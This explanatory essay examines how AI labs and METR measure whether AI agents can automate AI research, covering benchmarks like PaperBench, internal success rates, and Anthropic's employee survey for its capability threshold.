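The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* puts the first models between the 10th and 40th percentile of professional researchers over eight hours. The comparison depends heavily on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The experts gained more from extra time, and real research projects last much longer than 32 hours.

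### Replicating a paper, one requirement at a time

Most research doesn't produce a single number to improve. In 2025, Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference by writing the code from scratch. Each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which breaks the replication into smaller and smaller parts, down to requirements that a grader can mark as met or not met. A model grades all 8,316 requirements, about 416 per paper.

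The best agent at release, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours (best of three attempts), while o1 scored 27%. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the question to other disciplines.

The rubric gives partial credit, which is useful when no agent can replicate a whole paper but makes a middling score hard to interpret. Suppose a rubric gives 60% of its weight to writing the right code, 20% to running it and 20% to matching the published results. An agent that writes good code for every experiment but never runs it scores 60% without replicating anything. Another agent could get the same score by fully reproducing three of five experiments.

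| | MLE-bench | RE-Bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 75 prediction contests | 7 engineering problems | 20 papers |
| What the agent starts with | The data and the goal | A working solution and a way to score it | The finished paper |
| What decides the mark | Accuracy of the predictions | Improvement over the starting solution | About 416 requirements per paper |
| Human comparison | Past contestants | Experts in the same conditions | PhD-level researchers, on three papers |
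| Best early result | Medal in 16.9% of attempts | 10th to 40th percentile over eight hours | 21% |

### What the parts leave out

In all three tests, someone else has already decided what is worth doing. OpenAI classifies its researchers' use of agents with a scheme from Epoch AI that has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The scored tasks cover the build and run phases well, and part of the design and analyse phases. They leave out the decide phase, which involves choosing what to work on and when to give up.

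High-level planning also makes up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, partly because a decision takes little text to state. "Stop this project" is three words long and may save a team two months, while the code for a failed experiment can run to thousands of lines.

Marking that decision would be difficult. In the previous chapters, reviewers of research ideas agreed hardly more often than chance. A project's outcome shows whether the chosen direction worked, but not what the team would have discovered by choosing another.

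Scoring the steps of a project separately also hides how errors build up. If a project has ten steps that must all succeed and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, it finishes the project only 35% of the time. Its average score across the steps would still be 90%. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes will do better, but testing the steps separately doesn't show whether they can.

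### How OpenAI judges success on real tasks

Companies can study the tasks their own researchers give to agents instead of inventing tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at such work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, without human intervention, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

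The mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. If agents succeeded at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, routine tasks would have to grow from 8% to 65% of the total to raise the average from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. That is a very large shift, so better delegation probably explains only part of the rise.

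In OpenAI's September report, a model judges whether the agent succeeded in each session, and the analysis leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If the November figures use the same method, these omissions could change the success rate a lot. For example, if 150 tasks included 46 known successes, 54 known failures and 50 uncertain cases, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The length of each task is also an estimate of how long a person would have needed.

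*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. This order doesn't obviously follow Bloom's taxonomy. Monitoring means judging whether something has gone wrong, which belongs to Analyze or Evaluate, while much inference code applies known methods, which belongs to the lower level Apply. The order would fit if writing a new program counted as Create, the highest level, so the result depends on a debatable label.

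The two rates may not be equally strict either. Engineers can run inference code to see whether it is fast and gives the right output, but a missed fault in a training run may stay hidden for weeks. As with the HealthBench criteria, always giving the most common verdict can produce a high rate, so 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how often something was wrong.

Code that passes its tests may still not be usable. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real tasks from open-source projects, and 38% of its solutions passed tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR also reviewed 15 solutions by hand and found none good enough to merge as is. The model is old, but the result is a good reason to ask who decided that a delegated task had succeeded.

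### Measuring how much faster research has become

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different measure, which tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

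By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The rise from 1% to 26% looks dramatic partly because the figure counts only tasks in which Claude did most of the work. If Claude had done 45% of every task in February and 55% in August, the figure would have jumped from zero to 100%. Claude also graded its own contribution, and the models in the rubric studies often agreed with one another on marks that people disputed.

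Neither company's measure shows how much faster the research goes. To estimate that, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times with models from other companies included.

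METR also interviewed about 15 employees, but the estimate of pace comes from benchmarks that mostly have clear answers, so it has the same gap as the scored tasks. Models could be improving much faster at well-defined problems than at research. Outsiders also can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

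In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The two companies may really differ, or their indices may respond differently to the same change.

### Sixteen employees and a threshold

By early 2026, Anthropic could no longer use most of its automated tests to show that a model was incapable of AI research, because the scores were close to the maximum. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

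Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this as a no. METR expected the company to correct the report.

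The lowest answer is a bigger problem than the missing one, because it covers both a 1% and a 40% chance that a model can replace a researcher. A 40% chance is hardly reassuring, so even if all 16 employees had chosen the lowest answer, the result would have ruled out very little.

Contacting only the five also meant that answers could be corrected in only one direction. If two of the eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording favoured the same direction as the corrections. Its opening said that the company would use it for "ruling out or in" the threshold, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

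METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That record of use is better evidence than the survey, but it is available only after release. METR wasn't fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it didn't remove anything.

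The next decision was closer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it said that the overall factor was plausibly higher than 2. An estimate that could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 can't show whether the factor is above 2.

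Employees also have an interest in the answer. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold may bring stricter safeguards, delay a product and cost the company money. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. Companies can also gain from reporting high ability. OpenAI had announced that it would build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it declared, based on its own measurements, that it had succeeded. A company that sells coding agents also benefits when its staff praise them. The bias may therefore depend on whether a survey is about danger or productivity.

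### How well people judge their own speed

Honest employees can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

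The slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, which are much better. The misjudgement may well persist, because people still can't observe how long the same task would have taken without help. They may remember the agent producing a page of code in seconds and forget the time they spent waiting and correcting the code.

Reports from Anthropic's staff also differ from other measures of speed. According to BestHub's *Anthropic Warns*, 130 employees surveyed in May 2026 felt roughly four times as productive with Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast.

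These figures can all be right, because they concern different things. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the whole job gets faster by:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − share) + share / speed-up of that part)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher becomes 1.8 times as fast overall. Researchers also have to wait for computing power, so a company's progress may speed up by less than its researchers do. Kwa (2026) used economic models of this kind and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the quality of the code hadn't changed. Without that assumption, more code could just mean longer programs. Colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

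### Why companies still ask their staff

No scored task lasts as long as a research project, and staff see projects from the first idea to the result. A researcher may notice that an agent met every requirement but tested the wrong hypothesis, or that a promising result came from a fault in the data. The researcher also knows how much work it took to find such problems. This experience is more relevant than a medal in a Kaggle contest to whether a model could replace a colleague.

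Staff can also report differences that a success rate doesn't show. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. A benchmark with a fixed question could hardly have revealed that change. But outsiders can't check the researchers' account, because they don't know which insights Codex helped produce.

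Researchers' behavior may be more reliable evidence than their self-reports. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to leading agents, and the median answer was 40%. This question is more concrete than asking people how productive they feel, but the trade was hypothetical.

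Surveys would be easy to improve. METR recommends asking more people, using neutral wording, stating how long each person has used the model, and allowing any percentage as an answer, or at least adding an option such as "less than 1%". Companies could also test their employees' judgement by having them predict, before delegating a task, how likely the agent is to succeed. If a researcher predicts an 80% chance of success on each of 200 tasks and the agent completes only 120, the researcher is overestimating the agent. Someone other than the researcher would have to judge which tasks succeeded.

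Such a record would be most informative about tasks that end within days and have a clear result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that research-related abilities are also getting harder to measure. A good record on short tasks doesn't guarantee that someone can judge whether a model would choose a fruitful research programme, which may take a year to show results. But the record would give a company some reason to trust one employee's answer more than another's.
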